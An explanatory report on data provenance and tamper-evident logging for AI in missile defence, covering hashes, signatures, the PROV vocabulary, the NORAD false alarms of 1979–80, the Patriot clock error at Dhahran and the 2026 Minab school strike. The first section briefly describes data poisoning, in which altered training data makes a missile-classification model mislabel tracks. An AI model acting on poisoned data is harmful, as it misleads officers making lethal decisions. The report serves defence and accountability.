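# Data provenance and high-assurance logging for AI in defence and space

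## What provenance and logging mean when AI informs military and space decisions

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what changed it, when, and how. A log is a running record of what entered a system, what the software did with it, and what came out. Both are important in missile warning, target selection and satellite control, because people there act on software output within minutes and often have no way to check it themselves.

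Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to what such records have to cover. An engineer can read the rules in a conventional tracking program, but a machine-learning model uses patterns learned from examples, called training data, and nobody can reliably recover those examples from the finished model. Anyone who wants to know why the model labelled an object a missile therefore also needs some record of the training data, which may have been collected years earlier for another purpose.

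### One decision, from sensor to officer

The chain below is a simplified composite. Real systems differ, and governments keep most of the details secret.

1. An infrared detector on a satellite registers a patch of heat. The figure that reaches the ground already depends on more than the heat. A calibration table converts the detector's voltage into brightness, a clock supplies the time, and navigation data supplies the satellite's own position.
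2. A ground radar reports an object shortly afterwards. Fusion software works out whether the two reports concern the same object and, if they do, merges them into a track, which is a running estimate of position and velocity. The calculation needs figures for each sensor's usual error, and engineers may have set those at installation.
3. A model gives the track a label and a score, say "ballistic missile, 0.93". The training data enters here: recorded flights, simulated flights, and the labels that analysts attached to them. The track is seconds old and the examples may be five years old.
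4. Other software recommends a response. It draws on the status of the available interceptors, the rules of engagement and a ranking of what to protect. Daniel Karbler, a retired general who led the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, described how the Army makes that ranking in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), the transcript of a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Planners score each site for criticality, vulnerability, ease of recovery and threat, and then, Karbler added, politics may reorder the list.
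5. An officer decides. The officer sees a screen and perhaps hears a voice report, and has little view of the steps behind either. The decision is itself new data, and so is the state of the screen at that moment.

Step 3 is open to an unusual kind of attack called data poisoning, in which someone alters training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. An attacker who did this years ago needs no access to the satellite or the radar on the day the model is used. A log of that day alone would show sound sensor reports and the correct model file, followed by a wrong label.

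### Four properties that come apart

Provenance is one of four properties a user might want from data. Integrity means that nothing has changed the data since a given point. Authenticity means that the data comes from the source it names. Currency means that the data still describes the world at the time of use. Data can have any one of these properties and lack the other three.

Data with a full and accurate provenance record can still be altered, misattributed and out of date. For example, a training image might carry the name of an infrared satellite, although its record shows that a simulator produced it in 2019 and that a contractor later brightened it and added the satellite's name. The missile in the image might also have left service since then.

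A file can pass an integrity check even if its stated source is false and its contents are out of date. For example, a file on a shared drive might list air-defence batteries under the name of an intelligence agency that did not write it. Nobody knows who did, and the batteries have moved, but the file's fingerprint still matches the one an administrator recorded a year ago.

A radar report can be authentic and little else. It leaves the radar on a dedicated line, a faulty relay corrupts one digit of the altitude, and the message waits an hour in a queue. No device along the way keeps a record. The report did come from that radar. (In practice engineers usually test authenticity and integrity together, because the main tool for the job, the digital signature, checks both at once.)

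Data can even be current by luck. For example, someone might overwrite an old coordinate in a database with a guess that happens to be right, but leave the original radar's name on the entry and not record the change.

A record can be unaltered, authentic and fully documented but still inaccurate, as when a miscalibrated radar reports a position that is wrong by ten kilometres. Whether a record is still current is also harder to establish than its integrity or authenticity, because the answer depends on the world as well as the file. No calculation on a stored coordinate can show that a building is still used as it was when an analyst entered the coordinate. This problem bears on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

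### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns an input of practically any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. To check whether a file has changed, an administrator stores its hash where an attacker cannot reach it, then later recomputes the hash and compares the two.

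The storage place matters, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash will leave a perfect match. A digital signature deals with that weakness by bringing in a secret:

1. The radar's owner generates two linked numbers, a secret key that stays inside the radar and a public key that goes to every receiver.
2. For a message *m*, the radar computes the hash *H(m)*, combines it with the secret key to make a signature *s*, and sends *m* and *s* together.
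3. The receiver hashes whatever message arrived and runs a checking procedure on that hash, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching secret key made *s* for exactly that hash.

A successful check shows that a holder of the secret key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. It does not show whether the signer was the radar or a thief who copied the key. An old message also passes the check if an attacker replays it, so designers put a time and a serial number inside the signed message, and the receiver has to reject old messages.

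*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from staff at the software company Red Hat for documenting AI systems, recommends recording hashes or signatures at several points along the data supply chain. It would store context with them, including timestamps, sensor calibration, the algorithm version and the scripts that cleaned the data. These records protect the data only from the first hash onward, and training images that someone poisoned before then will pass every later check. The paper's claim that the records ensure nobody has tampered with the data is therefore too strong.

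Signatures also make trust depend on the hardware that holds the key and the code that checks the signature. Engineers want high assurance for these parts, meaning strong evidence, such as mathematical proof or exhaustive testing, that a component does what it should even under attack.

### Recording a radar track in PROV

Hashes and signatures protect a record but don't determine what it should contain. For that, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines it using three kinds of thing. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be running software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

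Here is an invented radar track in a shortened form of PROV's notation.

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(tracking-1, returns-1, 04:12:05)` | The tracking run began reading the radar returns at 04:12:05 |
| `used(tracking-1, calibration-17, 04:12:05)` | The run also read calibration file 17 |
| `wasGeneratedBy(track-88-v1, tracking-1, 04:12:09)` | The run completed version 1 of track 88 at 04:12:09 |
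| `wasDerivedFrom(track-88-v1, returns-1)` | The returns shaped the track |
| `wasAssociatedWith(tracking-1, tracker-software)` | The tracking program was responsible for the run |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(tracker-software, radar-crew)` | The program acted for the radar crew |
| `used(classify-1, track-88-v1, 04:12:10)` | The classification run read version 1 of the track |
| `used(classify-1, model-3.2, 04:12:10)` | It ran version 3.2 of the model |
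| `wasDerivedFrom(model-3.2, training-set-2021)` | The model came from the 2021 training set |
| `wasGeneratedBy(label-1, classify-1, 04:12:11)` | The run produced the label "ballistic missile, 0.93" |

An investigator can trace a label back to the training set. If someone finds poisoned images in the 2021 set, the investigator can use the same statements to find every label that depended on those images.

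The "v1" distinguishes this version of the track from later ones. New radar returns move the track every few seconds, and a PROV entity has fixed aspects, so each update needs its own entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may count as two entities, with the drive using one and generating the other. If a record identified the track only as "track 88", it could link the label to a position that the model never received.

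PROV also separates use from derivation. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the paint was used, but the painting does not derive from it. Fusion software might likewise read five sensor reports and discard two as noise. It used all five, but the track derives from only three. This difference matters a great deal if one of the discarded reports was the correct one. The standard leaves it to whoever writes the record to specify which inputs the output derives from.

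The main limit of the PROV format is that a record depends on whoever writes it. The documentation for prov, a software library for producing these records, describes provenance as somebody's account of events and allows conflicting accounts of the same thing to be equally valid PROV, so a false history can still be well formed. PROV's bundles let one record describe the origin of another, so a reader can at least find out whose account it is. A signature on the bundle can then tie the account to a key.

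### What a log is for

Warning a crew during operation is the most time-critical use. The software has only seconds, so it can check just a few things, such as whether a radar's calibration has expired, and it must show the result to someone who can act on it. If it raises too many false alarms, the crew will learn to ignore it.

Reconstruction after an incident can take months, but it needs far more material. Investigators want the software versions, synchronised clocks, and a record of exactly what the officer's screen showed. A memory that is overwritten every hour may be enough for the crew but leave investigators with nothing. Some reconstruction is much faster. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that during recent operations the agency collected and analysed data from its weapon systems every day, and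 that operators changed tactics within a day of seeing the adversary change (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

Accountability requires names and evidence of who had the authority to act. Karbler argued on the CSIS panel for pushing authority to fire down to the lowest possible level, because some threats appear with almost no warning. As more people hold that authority, it becomes more important for the log to record who held it at a given minute. PROV can represent this with its delegation relation, in which the agent who hands over a task retains some responsibility for the outcome. Outsiders must also be able to trust the log. An operator who could have secretly edited the record cannot use it to clear anyone, and tamper-evident logs address this by exposing later changes and deletions.

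### Golden Dome and AI in late 2026

Golden Dome, the US homeland missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would join all these steps on a continental scale. The system now in service is much smaller. According to CSIS, it has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, along with their sensors. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that this single layer was meant to stop a small North Korean attack and that the country has no defence against hypersonic or advanced cruise missiles.

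The rest is still planned or in prototype. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that existing systems would work together by 2028 and newer technology would follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out the president's order. Congress had not settled fiscal 2027 funding by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

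Golden Dome puts command and control, the software that connects sensors to weapons, first. In January Guetlein called it a "glue layer" over the existing command systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests checked that software and new links between sensors and weapons. The programme's deputy director said in November that the system had passed "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) noted that the Pentagon has released few specifics.

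Officials mostly describe AI in the programme as a future capability. Guetlein told the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee that AI would help "make sense of a greater array of data" and so give a better fire control solution, the calculation that aims an interceptor. That covers roughly steps 2 to 4 of the chain above. His prepared statement for the same hearing, *On Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (Guetlein, 2026), does not mention AI, and Collins listed AI and machine learning among the skills the Missile Defense Agency still needs to build up. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, went further in April. According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, he wants defences that no longer depend on decisions at human speed and can respond in milliseconds. No officer could review a decision in that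 time, so people could examine it only afterwards, through a log.

Recommendation software is also under development outside Golden Dome. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reported continuing concern about how the military will govern such agents. Engineers have developed models that forecast a satellite's telemetry (the measurements it sends to the ground about its own condition) and flag departures from the forecast. The US military is also prototyping AI for battle management in space.

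Golden Dome's design makes provenance harder to track. Army air defences now come as packages, each with its own sensor, interceptor and command post, so the data's route is largely known in advance. Lieutenant General John Rafferty of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command described the goal as "any sensor, best shooter, right C2" (command and control) in Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). With that design, the route could differ with every engagement. Investigators could not work it out from a wiring diagram, so the data would need an attached record of its history.

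Guetlein said that hacking of the defence industry began two days after the Senate confirmed his appointment in July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reported that a military task force plans a first stage of cyber protection, with passive detection of anomalies, by the end of 2026. At the April hearing of the Senate Armed Services subcommittee, Senator Jacky Rosen asked how the programme would ensure the integrity of its data layer. Guetlein, who had just said that cyber resilience was part of the design from the start, answered by describing redundancy: several layers, no single point of failure, and equipment that can run when cut off from the wider network. Redundancy keeps data flowing when a link goes down, but it protects integrity only if something compares the independent sources and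 acts on a mismatch. It gives no protection if every source feeds the same poisoned model.

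## False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 and the missed Scud in 1991

Military warning data was seriously wrong several times before anyone applied machine learning to it. NORAD issued false warnings of Soviet attacks in November 1979 and again in June 1980. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which then killed 28 Americans. Official investigators examined all of these failures, and how much they could establish depended heavily on the records made at the time.

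### How warnings reached the command posts

By 1979 the United States watched for missiles with satellites, whose infrared sensors detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars, which detected the missile itself some minutes later. In their investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this pairing a critical feature of the design. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so officers could check one against the other.

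NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the reports and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, to the Pentagon's command center, and to a reserve center in Maryland. The satellites and the newer coastal radars also sent data directly to all four command posts. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine-launched attack, one straight from the sensors and one that NORAD had calculated. The older radars that watched for Soviet land-based missiles reported only to NORAD.

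Officers at the four posts discussed doubtful data by conference call. They held 78 such calls about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Between October 1979 and June 1980 they raised four cases to a second level, the threat assessment conference, which brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two of the four began with data that no sensor had produced.

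### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off without him. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO) attributed the false warning to test scenario data that had inadvertently entered the live warning computers.

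Technicians were testing NORAD's new computer system, known as 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack passed into the regular warning display. Nobody could explain how the data had crossed from the test to the live display. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the wrong machine, and that version has lasted. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls it a distortion, although a State Department cable to NATO allies also blamed the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape.

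The Air Force gave that question to an operations review board, which worked much like an aircraft accident board. It ran tests for four months, ending on 14 February 1980. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not replicate the precise way a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

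In PROV's terms, the investigators could identify the entity, a simulated attack, and where it ended up, but they had no reliable account of the activity that moved it there. Later official statements sound more certain. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the June 1980 alarms, unlike the November 1979 one, could not be traced to improper test procedures. GAO also referred to procedural errors. Neither Brown nor GAO described any tests beyond the board's, so Hartinger's more cautious wording is more reliable.

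NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm but had not received the money, its briefers later told Senator Hart. After the alarm, it got a test facility outside the mountain for $16 million. With no testing on the live system, simulated data cannot reach the warning displays, whichever explanation of the alarm is right. This makes the separate facility a more reliable fix than retraining whoever allegedly loaded the tape.

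The US government had to defend the system before it understood the failure. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters. The State Department replied on 4 December that American forces were under reliable control. The review board ran its final test ten weeks later.

It is also unclear which alarm the most famous anecdote describes. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A further call raised the number to 2,200, and a last one cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. Gates's account mentions exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm, but the time of the call fits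 the June one, when SAC's display first changed at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

### The failing chip of June 1980

On 28 May 1980 a display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. SAC took no action and NORAD began a technical inquiry. The problem recurred on 3 June and lasted half an hour. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then, eighteen seconds later, a larger number, 200 according to the Department of Defense memo. SAC telephoned NORAD, where the crew saw no launches. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as its rules required. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already landed.

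These numbers came from a message that normally meant nothing, and Hart and Goldwater explain how it went wrong:

1. NORAD sent messages to the other posts all the time, so that they could see that the lines were working.
2. This filler had the same layout as a real attack warning. The fields for the number of missiles simply held zeros.
3. A device called a multiplexer assembled the message for transmission. One of its chips began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, at random, in different fields and for different command posts.
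4. The displays at the other end read "002" or "200" as a count of missiles, because in that field it was one.

The corrupted message was well formed, so the receiving equipment had no basis for rejecting it. A fault in a single bit would explain why a 0 became a 2, because the usual binary codes for these digits are 0000 and 0010.

GAO blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, and the missing checks were common ones. A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so changing any one bit causes a mismatch. A cyclic redundancy check covers a whole message. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed value using arithmetic without carries, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders.

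The sender has to calculate the check before the data reaches the parts that might fail, and the receiver has to compare it afterwards. If the multiplexer had calculated the remainder after its own chip had turned 000 into 200, the receivers would have got a false number with a valid check. This kind of check detects only accidental changes. An attacker can recompute the remainder, so detecting deliberate changes requires a digital signature.

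NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. That helped the crew there judge the situation, but it also meant they could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

### Why the alarm went no further

Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data was wrong. The sensors' own displays showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things. The last two clues were available partly by luck. If the chip had sent the same believable number to every post, only the absence of launches on the sensors' displays would have revealed the error. That check was weaker for land-based missiles because the radars facing them reported through NORAD, although the satellites still sent data directly to each post.

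Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war and that the human part of the system had worked. But the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference call itself had triggered the preparations. The senators also wondered whether crews investigating stray data could have dealt with a real attack at the same time.

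Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the June alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The worry was realistic, because in March 1980 a Soviet exercise had launched four submarine missiles, and the apparent path of one led to a threat assessment conference. If the false count had appeared during such an exercise, the direct sensor displays would have shown real launches at the same time, and the two would have been much harder to compare.

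### Finding the fault

*3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), reports that on 4 June staff analysed the data recordings, installed a software trap to catch the error, and returned the computers to the previous day's configuration. The false warnings reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June. The trap failed to stop them, and SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again.

The paper doesn't describe what the recordings showed, but it lists what the three incidents had in common. The computers were in the same configuration each time, large counts such as 200 and 2,000 appeared suddenly, and different command posts saw different numbers at different times. The differences between posts made an error in assembling each post's message more likely than an error in the warning calculation, which should have reached every post in the same form. NORAD traced the trouble to a 46-cent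 chip on a transmitter board.

Some doubt remained about the cause, because NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again under test. When Brown reported this to Carter in July, Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Several laboratories investigated whether tarnish on the chip's pins was to blame and ruled it out, though the contractor, Ford Aerospace, still named the chip as the cause. Without a clean test demonstration, the case against the chip rests on the pattern of errors and the recurrence on 6 June, while the November investigators had no recurrence to study.

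Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody kept records of false messages that NORAD's computers themselves had produced. NORAD spokesmen thought this happened perhaps two or three times a year. Without a record of those earlier errors, no one could tell whether 28 May was an isolated error or the start of a recurring problem.

The repairs in the table come from the senators' report and from GAO.

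| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Filler messages looked like attack warnings with zeros in them | Line checks got their own format, with no field for missiles |
| No check covered the assembly of a message | NORAD added parity and cyclic redundancy checks, and programs that trace each message through its preparation |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A new display showed outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded if a real warning went out |
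| SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack | Under most conditions the officer first compared NORAD's data with the direct sensor data |

The change of format may be the most useful of these, because a stray 2 in a line-check message can no longer be mistaken for a missile, even if the error goes undetected.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991 had working hardware and accurate radar returns, but its software assigned the wrong time to the returns. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to one conversion.

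When a Patriot radar finds an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be when the radar next looks and sets a window, called the range gate, around that point. The system ignores everything outside the window. If the object appears inside it, the computer treats the object as a confirmed Scud, and the system can intercept it. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time.

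The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software had to convert that count into seconds. This amounts to multiplying by 0.1, which binary cannot express exactly, just as decimal cannot express one third:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100110011… in binary

The Patriot's registers, its small working stores for arithmetic, held 24 bits. GAO's figures match a register that keeps 23 binary places after the point and drops the rest:

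0.00011001100110011001100

The lost digits come to about 0.000000095 seconds for each tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095367 gives 0.3433 seconds. GAO tabulated the effect on the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
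| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would reduce the final shift to about 575 metres but still put the gate in the wrong place. The table is probably nearer the truth, because Davis (1992), GAO's director of Army issues, testified in *Operation Desert Storm* that Iraq's modified Scuds travelled at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, or roughly 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second.

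GAO's explanation leaves out why the timing errors did not cancel. A prediction needs the time since the last radar return, which is the difference between two clock readings. If the software had converted both readings with the same faulty constant, their errors would have almost cancelled. Presumably, different parts of the program handled the time differently.

Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where batteries would move often and run in one place for only a few hours, during which the error is harmless. In the Gulf, batteries stayed put to guard airfields and cities, and by 25 February the one at Dhahran's air base had run for more than 100 hours. Its range gate missed the incoming Scud, so the battery never engaged it, and the missile hit an Army barracks.

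### The Israeli recordings

The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. Israeli commanders ran data recorders on their Patriots, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Project officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it reaches 50 per cent after about 20 hours and 250 per cent after 100 hours.

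Nobody in the Army did that calculation before the attack. Officials assumed that Israel's use of the system was unusual and that other crews did not run theirs for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how many hours was too long. The Dhahran battery must have last restarted its system around that day. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack, because wartime transport was slow.

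Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. If the message of 21 February had told the crew to restart at least every 20 hours, they could have avoided the problem without waiting for new software. The drift had already been measured from the recordings, but the Army had not turned that measurement into an instruction telling crews how often to restart.

Almost none of this evidence came from American batteries. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders generally chose not to use the portable external recorders available because they believed that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video evidence on the effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, found that digital recorders were in use for only three of roughly 47 engagements.

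The commanders' fear was understandable, since a battery that shuts down during an attack can't protect anyone. But they accepted planned shutdowns of an hour or two for each of the war's six software changes, and GAO mentions no shutdown caused by a recorder in Israel. Collecting evidence conflicts with safety only where a recorder can disturb the system it records, and designers can separate the recorder from that system.

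### How many Scuds did the Patriot hit?

The missing recordings mattered again after the war. On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush had told workers at the Massachusetts factory that built the Patriot that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) records that the official figure fell from 100 per cent during the war to 96, 80, 70 and finally 52 per cent. By then the Army had high confidence in only 25 per cent.

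GAO examined the claimed 70 per cent success rate for the Patriot. The project manager had counted a success whenever a Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or pushed it off course and out of the defended area. Davis told a House subcommittee that the two main documents behind the figure did not support it.

One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf and offices in the United States. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. In others, the call notes recorded a Scud as diverted, but the spreadsheet listed it as destroyed. The compiler was not surprised, because the spreadsheet was made to keep colleagues informed of events and was never meant as an analysis. It may have been adequate for that purpose, but it became misleading when the project manager used it for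 another. A provenance note marking it "unverified, from telephone calls" might have prevented this.

The other document was a draft study by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory of damage on the ground. It covered about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia and assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found warhead damage, although some units had not looked for any. One engineer had done the fieldwork in 24 days, arriving days or weeks after each impact, when soldiers had often filled the craters and cleared the debris. A photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

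The Patriot's computer recorded results, but they were weak evidence. It registered a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the computer would count a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead. Moreover, many targets were pieces of Scuds that had broken up in flight. Such a record can accurately show what the computer calculated, but only an independent measurement could have established what happened in the sky.

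Better data existed for some engagements. Patriot operators could print a missile's track, with its speed, position and projected path, but only by pressing a button at that moment. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for the same subcommittee, Congressional Research Service analyst Hildreth (1992) found such printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills that the Army claimed. The Army's other claims relied heavily on after-action reports and memory.

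Hildreth had a recent example of how badly memory can fail. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Officers misremembered facts as basic as whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and the ship's radar tapes showed they were wrong. One operator reported pressing the right button when he had pressed the wrong one 23 times.

In September a follow-up, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, that a warhead had been destroyed in about 9 per cent of engagements. Weaker evidence supported another 16 per cent. Together these make up the 25 per cent in which the Army had "high confidence". Lewis and Postol quote the Patriot's deputy project manager as saying that the Army was more confident about these engagements than about the others, but was not sure of them.

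With a correct clock, the battery at Dhahran could have fired at the Scud, but given the low figures, nobody can say with confidence that this would have saved the barracks.

None of this proves that the Patriot hit only 9 per cent of its targets. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, argued that something must have been stopping the Scuds, because dozens fell on inhabited areas of Israel and Saudi Arabia without the devastation their explosives should have caused. The House Committee on Government Operations answered that some Scuds broke up and landed as duds even though no Patriot had engaged them. Major General Jay Garner replied for the Army that a war is not a test range, and that the Patriot had succeeded operationally, though without scientific proof.

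The US Army had filmed none of the engagements, so the two sides had to rely on television news footage. Theodore Postol of MIT studied about 25 intercept attempts on video and judged that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected that a Scud travels some 35 metres between video frames, which makes a hit look like a late explosion behind the target. That uncertainty is too small to explain a miss of several hundred metres, but it can hide the difference between a hit and a near miss, because a Patriot had to explode within a few metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it.

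## Outdated target data and the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Its record in the US targeting database was about ten years out of date and still listed it as part of that base.

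The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind it comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg interviewed some of them for two long articles published in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CNN relied on three unnamed sources for its main report in July. Outlets in several countries summarised that report, but their versions rely on the same three sources and do not corroborate them. The satellite images are stronger evidence because others can check them.

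### The strike and the death toll

Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, puts the number at three. In its account, the principal moved the pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile then hit that room.

The missiles seem to have hit the coordinates their operators chose. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the neighbouring naval compound and a seventh on the school, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. A UN fact-finding mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building. This suggests that the error lay in the target data rather than in the missiles' guidance.

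Nobody has published a final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International reported 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The local prosecutor's figures, given in the Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, are the same as Amnesty's, so the two may not be independent. Iranian authorities gave The New York Times a total of at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Bloomberg's estimate was 120 children and nearly 200 dead overall in June, and at least 123 children and more than 150 dead overall in September.

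Most of these figures probably came from Iranian officials. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that nobody outside the regime had confirmed them. However, Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of victims to details on body bags and caskets, which partly supports the lists. About 120 children looks like the safer figure, because the later accounts give numbers close to it.

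### How the record fell behind the building

Satellite images show the change from base to school. The December 2025 image in the table below comes from CNN, by way of *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary by China's state news agency Xinhua.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the naval base stand in one compound | Satellite image |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance | Satellite image |
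| 2017 | Builders have apparently finished the dividing walls and entrances | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Bright walls, a soccer pitch and play markings are visible | Satellite image |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the database | Unnamed officials |
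| December 2025 | People are apparently playing in the school yard | Satellite image |
| Before the strike | US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations against Iran, creates coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawks hit the school | Satellite images, video, missile fragments |

The analyst's 2019 remark was correct, and the US military had it for seven years, but commanders never received it. The New York Times reported that the analyst had thought the building looked like a school and had told one other person. Bloomberg later reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that at least two of the systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically not been connected to the official database.

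The Times also reported that targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there, so the age of the images can't be the whole explanation. The label "IRGC facility" was older than the images, and whoever viewed them either did not question the label or had no way to correct it.

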